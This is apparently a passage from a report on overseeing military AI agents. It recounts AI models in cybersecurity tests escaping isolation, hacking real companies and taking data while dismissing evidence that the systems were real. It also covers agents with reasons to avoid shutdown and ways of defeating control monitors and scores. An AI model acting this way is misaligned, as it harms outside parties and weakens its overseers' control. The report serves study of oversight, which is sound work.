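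The simulation gap does help with containment. A CybORG policy picks from a list of actions such as "restore machine 12", which do nothing outside the simulator until an engineer connects them to real tools. Language-model agents don't need that step, because they type the same commands as a human administrator. Whether a command affects a copy or a real company's server depends on how well the operators have isolated the test network.

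### Language-model agents as attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The agent sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so its operators still had to check its results.

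Developers also have their own models attack test networks before release to find out what they can do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began with 40 exercises in February 2025 and has added more as its models have improved. The exercises are open-ended, so the model can choose its own method. Most run without an internet connection, and this isolation matters more as models become more capable.

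### The incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an intrusion that outside researchers later examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

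The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records from tests, training and other internal work. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review. In September Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search could still have missed a case that neither stage recognised.

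The four incidents involved seven runs. In each run, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it breaks into a fictional organisation's system to retrieve hidden text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability. In each run, the model actively worked for 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

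| Model | What it did outside the test | What it wrote about its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | Treated the system as part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Entered a real company's system and took user data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
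| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Mostly called its surroundings simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one outside organisation's systems | Called the internet a replica, then recognised a real company | The model stopped |

Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. That is low, but developers run such tests many thousands of times. Other testers may have been luckier or more careful. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no sign of agents hacking third parties.

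The stop mechanism also failed in the January incident. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish and tried to end the exercise, but a second set-up error prevented the stop command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but between attempts it kept looking for other ways to complete the task.

### The model that stopped

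The internal research model came closest to doing what a supervisor would want. After its assigned target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It decided that this internet was a replica and attacked other systems. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped attacking it.

In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign that its newest model behaved better. The company then replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. It backed off every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

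If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but in either case a supervisor could not rely on the model to stop in time.

### Mistaking the world for a test

Anthropic initially wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said this claim had been too strong, because it relied on what the models had written. By then, researchers had tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. They showed each result from the original run, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly said so after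 only 1% of its actions.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was simulated. Later it mistook automatic security scanners at real companies for part of the exercise.

The researchers also replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to its plan. When they added clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. Only a blunt statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

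An agent can doubt real evidence without any intent to deceive. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 tasks it has met were simulated, and it now sees a sign that is 100 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real are then 100 to 999, or about a 9% chance. The same sign would appear more often in a more realistic test network, so it would be even weaker evidence. Engineers who narrow the gap between simulation and reality therefore make it harder for an agent to tell a test from the real world.

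Even a 9% chance of attacking a stranger's computer is a good reason for an agent to stop and ask, so it is dangerous for the agent to treat "this is probably simulated" as permission.

Anthropic found Mythos 5 making this inference in training too. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. The model was right that it was simulated, so nobody was harmed and the model had no reason to learn caution. Anthropic suspects that training so often in simulations biases models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible but unproven, because the behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

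Calling an environment a sandbox in an agent's instructions therefore does not contain the agent. Here the label was false, and it may well have done harm by giving the models a reason to dismiss what they saw.

### Set-up errors or bad conduct

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. A harness is the software that runs a test. Good evidence supports this view. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and none of the intrusions would have happened if the isolation had worked. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and in the Opus 4.7 case the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company.

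Some of the replays also support it. When the researchers added a reminder to attack only the named targets, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When they told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, 23% of those in which the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and none of those in which the operator forbade it.

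However, the same experiments give reasons to blame the agents' conduct. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in only 40% of replays when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Opus 4.7 usually said it had permission to enter the company's system, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had. It could have considered that question before acting, but its reasoning raised it in only 1.5% of replays.

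Differences between models are the most convincing evidence about their conduct, because a set-up error cannot explain why some models behave much worse than others in the same situation. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, so these figures do not estimate how often they would do this in normal use.

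Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

By September Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign that they pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. This conclusion is more convincing than the July account, because a careful human tester who found real customers' data would have stopped to ask, even with the same bad instructions. The set-up errors do explain how the models reached real systems, and better instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm. Most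 of this evidence comes from a company investigating its own products, often with language models grading the results, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and asked its partners to accept new rules before resuming. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this restriction before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for solutions outside the test environment. The instructions must state what the model may attack, and should give orders, such as "do not access the internet", rather than descriptions that may turn out to be false.

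There is little public evidence of how well the new isolation rules work. Anthropic searched recent internal tests that had run inside its own sandbox software and found no model that had broken out. It also found several configuration errors that models had used, though none led to an intrusion outside the sandbox. Such errors are apparently common enough that one check by the people who built the environment is not enough.

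A new live monitor watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to leave a test. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but has not published detection or false-alarm rates. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A supervisor that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake, much as the Patriot crews repeated their computer's.

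Anthropic gave METR access to records and employees for an outside investigation, and the employees may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported on this wider access in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing. METR's findings on the four incidents do not appear to be public yet.

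Anthropic also changed its training by repairing or removing tasks that models could complete only by cheating, and by adding tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks its way. It had already tried some of the added tasks in one version of Mythos 5. A second version left them out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

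In a later experiment, Anthropic rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models also did better in other tests. When a task required probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

These improvements may not carry over fully to the real world. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in the simulated exercise only when they wrote that it was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in AISI's scenario because of better training or because they noticed the test. Chupilkin's war questions had the same problem, since a sentence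 about testing changed the answers.

### How far this applies to armed forces

All these incidents involved commercial models in civilian tests, so their rates cannot be used to predict how often a military agent would make the same mistake. The incidents are least relevant to policies like those that fly the X-62 or defend a network in CybORG, because such policies do not reason about whether their surroundings are real. They respond the same way to the same inputs, so their containment depends entirely on what engineers connect them to.

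The incidents are more relevant to language-model agents that plan operations or work on networks. Armed forces also train in simulators and hold exercises on realistic networks, sometimes with the equipment they would use in war. Exercises can mix real and simulated parts, as when the X-62 flew real manoeuvres against simulated opponents. An agent that moves between exercises and operations could take an operation for an exercise and act recklessly, or take an exercise for an operation and produce test results that mislead its commanders. An enemy may try to cause the first mistake by making real systems look like part of an exercise.

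Some of the remedies should transfer well to military test centres, which can verify their isolation, make sure that the command to abandon a task works and monitor long runs as they happen. But an agent sent to operate on an enemy's network cannot be cut off from the outside world, so it has to be limited by a list of permitted targets and an authority check outside the agent. Safeguards that block cyberattacks would also block such a mission, so an armed force would have the same reason to switch them off as the testers had.

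A mistake could also have worse consequences. Anthropic was able to notify the organisations its models had entered and work with them on repairs. But a foreign government that discovered an intrusion from a military test network might reasonably take it for an attack. It would find it hard to verify an assurance that the agent had thought it was in an exercise, and would probably not believe it.

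## What supervisors should watch and when they should step in

An agent that may be mistaken has a reason to let a person check its plan before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reason is strong enough for an agent to leave its off switch alone. This depends partly on how often the supervisor is wrong. Supervisors could often be wrong in war, because they are tired and rushed, and an opponent is trying to mislead them.

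### When an agent gains from a veto

In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims for the best result for the person but is uncertain how good the action is. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot believes that the action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth

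0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

A perfect supervisor allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so asking first is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot therefore gains 2 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person never worsens the expected result, and improves it whenever the robot's estimates allow for both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

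If the supervisor makes the wrong choice one time in five, asking is worth only

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8.

This is less than 7, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer. With these payoffs, that happens once the supervisor is wrong more than about 18% of the time.

Most of that loss comes from vetoing good actions. In this game, a supervisor who approves everything leaves the robot with 7, the same as it would get by acting alone, but also prevents no harm.

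The paper's own model of human error is more favorable to supervisors because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under that model, a person who wrongly blocks the +10 action 20% of the time would allow the −20 action only about 6% of the time. Asking is then worth 7.08, which is barely enough. In combat, people may well make more mistakes when more is at stake, because the most dangerous decisions often allow the least time and an opponent works hardest to disguise them.

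Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler should not be given an off switch. This reasoning may not hold for an exhausted operator, because the robot decides whether to ask using its own estimates, which may be wrong. If an enemy has planted a false target, the true chance of a bad action might be 50%. Acting is then worth −5, while asking a supervisor who errs one time in five is worth +2. A robot that still estimates the chance at 10% would skip the check when it is most valuable.

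Designers could make the robot less sure of itself. In the paper's calculations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easier to switch off but achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot may also know things that the supervisor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that in such cases an agent sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For example, it may have seen evidence that would persuade the person but be unable to pass it on. Better communication never lowers the expected result, but adding a limited channel, such as a partly jammed radio link, can make the agent defer less often.

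The robot's reason to defer also depends on who can press the switch. A shutdown by a sensible person is evidence that the action was bad, but a shutdown caused by lightning is not. If an enemy can trigger a shutdown by jamming the link, any shutdown is weaker evidence that the action was bad, and an agent that reasoned this way would have less reason to defer to it.

This reasoning concerns idealised agents. A dogfighting policy does not reason about its supervisor, and nobody has shown that language-model agents reason this way. But even an agent whose goal is to help may have reasons to avoid a veto, so an armed force should not rely on the agent to allow itself to be stopped.

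### A score for control

Sahoo's March 2026 framework for military agents places restrictions outside the agent and tightens them as the commander's control weakens. It measures six ways to lose control, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control.

| Failure | What happens | Measure | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread order | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Agreement between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
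| Absorbed correction | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour as a share of the intended change, divided by a target | 0.6 |
| Resistant belief | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | 1 minus the largest gap between their confidence levels, as a share of a set maximum | 0.6 |
| Irreversible commitment | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the irreversibility budget left | 0.3 |
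| Outdated picture | The operator no longer knows what the agent is doing | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed update, as a share of a set maximum | 0.5 |
| Spreading loss of control | Agents react defensively to a compromised one and then look compromised themselves | Share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The control score is the lowest of the six:

*control score* = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

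Sahoo uses the lowest of the six measures as the score because good performance on five cannot make up for losing control on the sixth. The score then determines how much the agents may do.

| Control score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent updates and tests |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, with the irreversibility budget frozen |
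| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect themselves and hold position; every other action needs explicit authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

The irreversibility budget limits small steps that add up. Each action has a score from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting permission to release a weapon). The agent keeps a running total and must stop for new authorisation when the total reaches the commander's limit. With a limit of 5, fifty actions that score 0.1 each would use up the budget. The group also has a limit, so that eight agents cannot together cause a lot of irreversible harm by each doing a little.

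The budget is only useful if the scores are accurate. A drone's target report might score 0.1 because an operator can retract the message, but retracting it won't undo an artillery strike that relied on it. Whoever sets the scores has to consider what other people and machines will do with each message.

Supervisors can also test their control with probes, small and harmless orders such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. Probes must look like routine orders so that the agent cannot obey them selectively. If a drone ignores a probe, the operator gets an early warning, but it may obey probes and still resist a correction that conflicts with its main goal.

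### From 0.92 to 0.58 and back

Sahoo's river mission begins with a control score of 0.92. After 23 minutes, the false target makes the beliefs of three of the eight drones diverge from the commander's. The score falls to 0.64, and the commander asks for more frequent updates and sends the three drones a probe.

At 28 minutes, one drone only partly obeys the order to disregard the target. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to do anything irreversible. At 33 minutes, the commander resets that drone's belief about the target to neutral and makes it start again from approved sources. The system also warns the other drones about the false sensor feed. The score recovers to 0.71, then reaches 0.86 after a scheduled update at 45 minutes.

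The scenario is invented and the thresholds are untested. Sahoo states that the six measures still need calibration, so the numbers illustrate how the scheme is meant to work but are not evidence of whether it would work.

They also reveal some problems with the design. Sahoo attributes the fall to 0.58 to the drone that resisted its correction, but the measure for corrections was 0.67 at the time. The lowest measure was the belief gap. The drone had made only 40% of the intended change, yet because Sahoo divides by a target of 60%, the result stayed above its own alert threshold of 0.6. A drone could ignore 64% of a correction before that alert sounded. (The starting score omits this division. With it, the mission would have started at 0.95.)

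More seriously, once the agents have spent 40% of the budget, the budget measure falls to 0.6, and any further spending puts the group under restricted autonomy and freezes the rest of the budget. A commander who sets a limit of 5 therefore allows only about 2. The measure also cannot recover unless the commander adds to the budget. It stood at 0.71 after 33 minutes, so somebody must have added to the budget before the score reached 0.86, but the scenario doesn't include this step. A designer could fix this by checking the budget separately from the score.

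It is also unclear how a commander would obtain some of the measures during a mission. Testers can compare an agent's reading of an order with the meaning they wrote down beforehand, but a commander under fire will not write down the intended meaning of every order.

The belief measure shows disagreement but not who is right. On USS Vincennes, the computer was right about the altitude and the crew was wrong, so resetting the computer's belief would have removed the correct figure. Sahoo makes the human's judgement the default unless a higher authority finds that the operator is compromised. This keeps authority clear, but someone should look for independent evidence before any reset.

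### An opponent who lowers the score

Because the score is the lowest of six measures, an enemy can lower it by lowering just one of them. Jamming the link does this without deceiving or damaging any drones. Suppose the longest permitted time between updates is 60 minutes. Jamming the link for more than 24 minutes lowers the update measure, and so the whole score, below 0.6, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. After 48 minutes, the score falls below 0.2 and the whole group has to stand down.

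Sahoo describes subtler versions of this attack. An enemy could forge evidence that a reliable sensor feed is compromised, so that the commander erases accurate information. It could also make healthy drones look abnormal, so that the system isolates them. If four of the eight drones looked abnormal, the group measure would fall to 0.5, which would trigger restrictions on the other four as well.

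Accidents can have the same effect. If each of the six measures has an independent 2% chance of a false dip at each check, the chance that at least one dips is about 11%. An average would be steadier, but it would hide serious failures. At 28 minutes, the average of Sahoo's six measures was 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions.

Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them within approved ranges and including such attacks in tests. Secret thresholds make it harder to push the score just below a limit, but they do little against a jammer that can drive a measure to zero. It might be better to restrict only the functions that the failing measure affects, as with separate presets for a lost link. Drones that never received the false data would then not have to return home because of it.

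### Permission outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, proposed a simpler arrangement in a June 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. A separate mechanism would check whether the agent has permission at the moment it tries to act, instead of measuring the whole relationship between agent and commander.

The proposal has three parts. First, the check sits outside the AI model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model does not control, so an opponent who persuades the model to treat an attack as an exercise must still get past the check. Second, before a high-stakes action the system waits a limited time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. Third, the system's authority depends on the stakes. A drone might move or collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit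 approval. Each request has one of four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort.

No one needs to understand the model to use the check, which helps units that receive systems they did not build. The check also corrects a weakness of on-the-loop supervision, in which a system treats the lack of an objection as consent. Under Oktenli's arrangement, if the link fails, the system treats the lack of a response as a refusal.

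Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Checking each action does not solve this unless the check keeps a record of earlier actions. Sahoo's irreversibility budget could supply that record, so the two proposals would work better together.

The check must also cover every way the action could happen. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) expresses this formally. A veto has complete coverage only if using it defeats every feasible combination of people and systems that could carry out the action. At the river, a supervisor might block a drone's direct message to the artillery. But if the drone also updates a shared map from which the gunners choose targets, the shells can still be fired. Routes like this multiply as armies link their software, which is the concern of Oktenli (2026), in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?*

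Evidence for these mechanisms is still thin. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to DARPA, Oktenli reports 350 simulated runs of a system that reduces a machine's authority as its sensors become less trustworthy. The system took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time, compared with 42.3% for one with a single on-off threshold. Oktenli proposed testing it next on a small rover. Oktenli has four provisional patents on mechanisms of this kind, so independent tests would be valuable.

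### When inaction is the worse mistake

A default of inaction can lead to deaths when a missile is on its way, as can a filter that blocks launches. Patriot crews faced this problem in 2003 after the US Air Force took away their authority to fire.

The better default depends on the two possible mistakes. Suppose a missile would kill 50 people if it got through, while a mistaken shot would kill the two crew members of a friendly aircraft. If we count all lives equally and assume that the interceptor never misses, firing is the better choice once the chance of a real missile exceeds

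2 / (50 + 2) ≈ 4%.

If the mistaken shot would instead hit an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance must exceed

290 / (50 + 290) ≈ 85%.

The example shows why one default cannot suit both an empty stretch of ocean and a busy air route, although real commanders do not weigh lives this simply and the law does not let them treat civilians as just another number in a calculation. Oktenli's scale is based mainly on the harm an action could do, but in self-defence the harm from failing to act can be just as irreversible.

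A commander can deal with this by giving permission in advance under narrow conditions. For the next two hours, for example, a ship's defences might fire automatically at any object approaching faster than an airliner can fly, inside an area closed to civil traffic. The external mechanism would check these conditions instead of waiting for a person, and the defences would still not fire unless every condition was met. An enemy could still send fast decoys to use up the interceptors, but that is better than letting it switch off the defences.

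Advance permission needs an expiry time, and somebody has to track changes to it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that several temporary relaxations can combine into a capability that nobody reviewed as a whole. One officer might enlarge the area, another might lower the minimum target speed to catch slow cruise missiles, and a third might extend the hours. Each change could be reasonable, but together they might allow the ship to fire on an airliner. The paper also predicts that outdated permissions and mistaken authentication will be most common when parts of the command network are down and nobody can easily correct them.

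### The dispute over late vetoes

Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, want people to stay actively involved during operations. In *Losing the Loop*, they are concerned about automation bias, and also that the system chooses which information and options supervisors see. If the system then helps assess the results of its own recommendations, commanders may mistake its consistency for accuracy.

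Annett and Giordano conclude that passive monitoring is not enough. They want system outputs that people can question, decision logs that auditors can inspect, and compulsory human checkpoints when a conflict reaches set levels of escalation. Operators should be required, not just allowed, to examine recommendations.

Michael Santoro, a management professor who also writes for the Modern War Institute, thinks that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm in combat. In Santoro's example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and an operator has to judge from a particular van's movements, timing and surroundings whether it carries explosives or a family. Santoro argues that engineers can put those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that if they aren't, a frightened and tired person's intuition is a poor basis for killing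 someone.

For Santoro, the main decision is how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer wrongful attacks. Political and military leaders should make that decision in advance, through doctrine, rules of engagement and system design. Operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of its targets, without intervening in individual decisions.

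This is a strong argument against asking an operator to make policy in ten seconds. In the self-defence example, the right threshold moved from 4% to 85% depending on facts that commanders can often know beforehand. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, also thinks the focus on the final moment is too narrow. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026) points out that people had identified shortcomings in the Aegis displays but had not corrected them before Iran Air 655 was shot down.

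However, operators sometimes know more than the system, and Santoro's case against late vetoes assumes that they don't. An operator may have just heard on the radio that an ambulance is using the road, or may see the van stop outside a school that is missing from the map. An opponent who has found a flaw in the design can also exploit it until engineers release a new version, and during that time an operator who notices the trick may be the only protection.

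Watching for patterns also has limits. Suppose a system normally classifies 5% of vehicles as threats. If it classifies 12 of the next 100 as threats, the supervisor has good reason to worry, because chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one in 230 such batches. But by then the system may have fired on several innocent people. And a weapon like Patriot, which engaged only 11 targets in the 2003 war, fires too rarely to show much of a pattern.

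*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision to fire made twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos still argues that people should make lethal decisions in close combat, because they can judge intent and context in ways that machines cannot, though autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean. The example also supports Santoro, since an elite, experienced team with several sources of information got it wrong. Ramos thinks an AI system that checked the sources for contradictions might have helped. That seems the better lesson, because a second check is useful when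 it can fail for different reasons from the first, whether a person or a machine performs it.

Santoro keeps people monitoring during operations, while Annett and Giordano move human authority into design and advance authorisation at their two highest levels of autonomy. The two sides disagree mainly about a person's ability to correct individual decisions in between. Both cite DoD Directive 3000.09 in support, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive in June 2026.

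For a late veto to be worth having, reviewers need adequate information, competence, enough time and a practical ability to refuse, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). If one of these is missing, the commander should narrow the task or slow it down until all four are in place. If that would lose the battle, it is more honest to treat the system as autonomous and set its limits beforehand.

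### Too many flags for one reviewer

Time is often the missing condition. If eight drones each raise two flags a minute, a single reviewer receives 16 flags a minute and has

60 / 16 = 3.75 seconds

for each one. The operator at the river needed 10 seconds to judge a target. At that speed, one reviewer clears six flags a minute while ten more join the queue. After five minutes, 50 are waiting, and a new one will wait more than eight minutes. The artillery was due to fire after 20 seconds.

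Sixteen flags a minute, at 10 seconds each, add up to 160 seconds of work, so three reviewers can just keep up on average. But flags arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, a flag would wait an average of about 24 seconds for a reviewer, which is still too long. A fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to about 3 seconds. An army that wants careful review of these eight drones therefore needs four people, when much of the appeal of autonomous drones is that one person can manage many.

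An overloaded reviewer is likely to start approving flags without examining them, which ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls rubber-stamping. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that redoing the machine's analysis loses the speed that justified using it, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it can only check that a target looks roughly as expected. This check catches some obvious errors but cannot verify the reasoning behind a target list.

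The article cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, relied on target lists from a system called Lavender that they could not properly check. It also gives an example without AI, in which Microsoft employed American "digital escorts" to enter changes to sensitive government systems for engineers in China, but the escorts often did not understand the changes. In both cases, review added delay without much protection.

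The Cipher Brief also argues for removing some reviews. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to approve every repair may be too late. It is sensible to drop prior approval for automatic repairs to an isolated computer, because an administrator can reverse a bad repair, whereas a strike is irreversible.

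An automatic monitor can reduce the load by sorting the flags first. If it passes on one in ten, a single reviewer has 37.5 seconds for each. But the reviewer never sees the flags the monitor discards, and an opponent will try to make an attack look like one of them. The opponent can also trigger harmless flags. Tripling the number of flags to 48 a minute would leave a reviewer without the monitor 1.25 seconds for each.

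Sahoo's framework could make the overload worse. Each drone sends a status summary every 15 minutes. If the commander needs one minute to read and confirm each summary, the eight drones take up 8 of every 15 minutes. Under the framework, updates become more frequent when the control score falls. If the interval halves, the summaries would require 16 minutes of work every 15 minutes, while the enemy is attacking. Sahoo recognises the problem and suggests that AI could handle routine monitoring, but people would still have to supervise that AI.

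Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, December 2026). Monitors that read an agent's stated reasons therefore also need to check its actions and their effects.

### Dividing the work between layers

No single supervisor has both the speed to stop a dive and the knowledge to tell whether an attack is lawful. Armed forces therefore need several layers of supervision, each doing what the others cannot. Layers that rely on the same sensor can fail together, so at least one should have a separate source of information.

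The slower layers have their own weaknesses. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, published Australian doctrine doesn't define the standard a commander must meet when AI recommends a strike and the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds. A commander who doesn't know what counts as an adequate check may check too little or delay an urgent decision.

Exercises can show whether the layers work together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* recommends testing whether officials can work out who has authority and find independent evidence when they are tired, short of specialists and facing conflicting orders. Each exercise should address one stated question, such as whether commanders can still withdraw a permission after an identity system fails. Including the preparation period will also reveal permissions and habits that build up before a crisis.

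| Layer | What it sees | How fast it acts | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits, such as a safety filter or an external permission check | Measured quantities, requested actions and current permissions | Usually a fraction of a second; longer if it waits for a person | Any action that breaks a written limit, if every route passes through the check | Sensors are deceived, a limit is missing or badly set, or an opponent exploits a known limit |
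| Automatic monitor | Actions, messages, records and sometimes written reasoning | Seconds if it runs live | A suspicious step, or the agent's whole task | It believes the agent's account, misses a new kind of attack or raises too many alarms |
| Operator | The display, plus anything learned from other sources | Seconds to minutes | A single action, if the link works and there is still time | Overload, automation bias, jamming or the same false data that misled the agent |
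| Commander | Reports from several units, orders and the wider situation | Minutes to hours | A mission, a type of action or a permission given earlier | Reports arrive late, old permissions stay in force or temporary exceptions add up |
| Later review | Saved records, witness accounts and the actual result | Days to months | A repetition of the failure | Records are missing, the cause is unclear or nobody makes the recommended changes |

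## Rules, commands and the dispute over human judgement

A supervisory layer exists only if somebody is required to build, test and staff it. In the United States that duty comes mainly from DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

### What the directive requires

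The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) took effect in November 2012. The department replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

The directive's best-known rule requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. US diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of the weapon. On this reading, a commander may exercise this judgement hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

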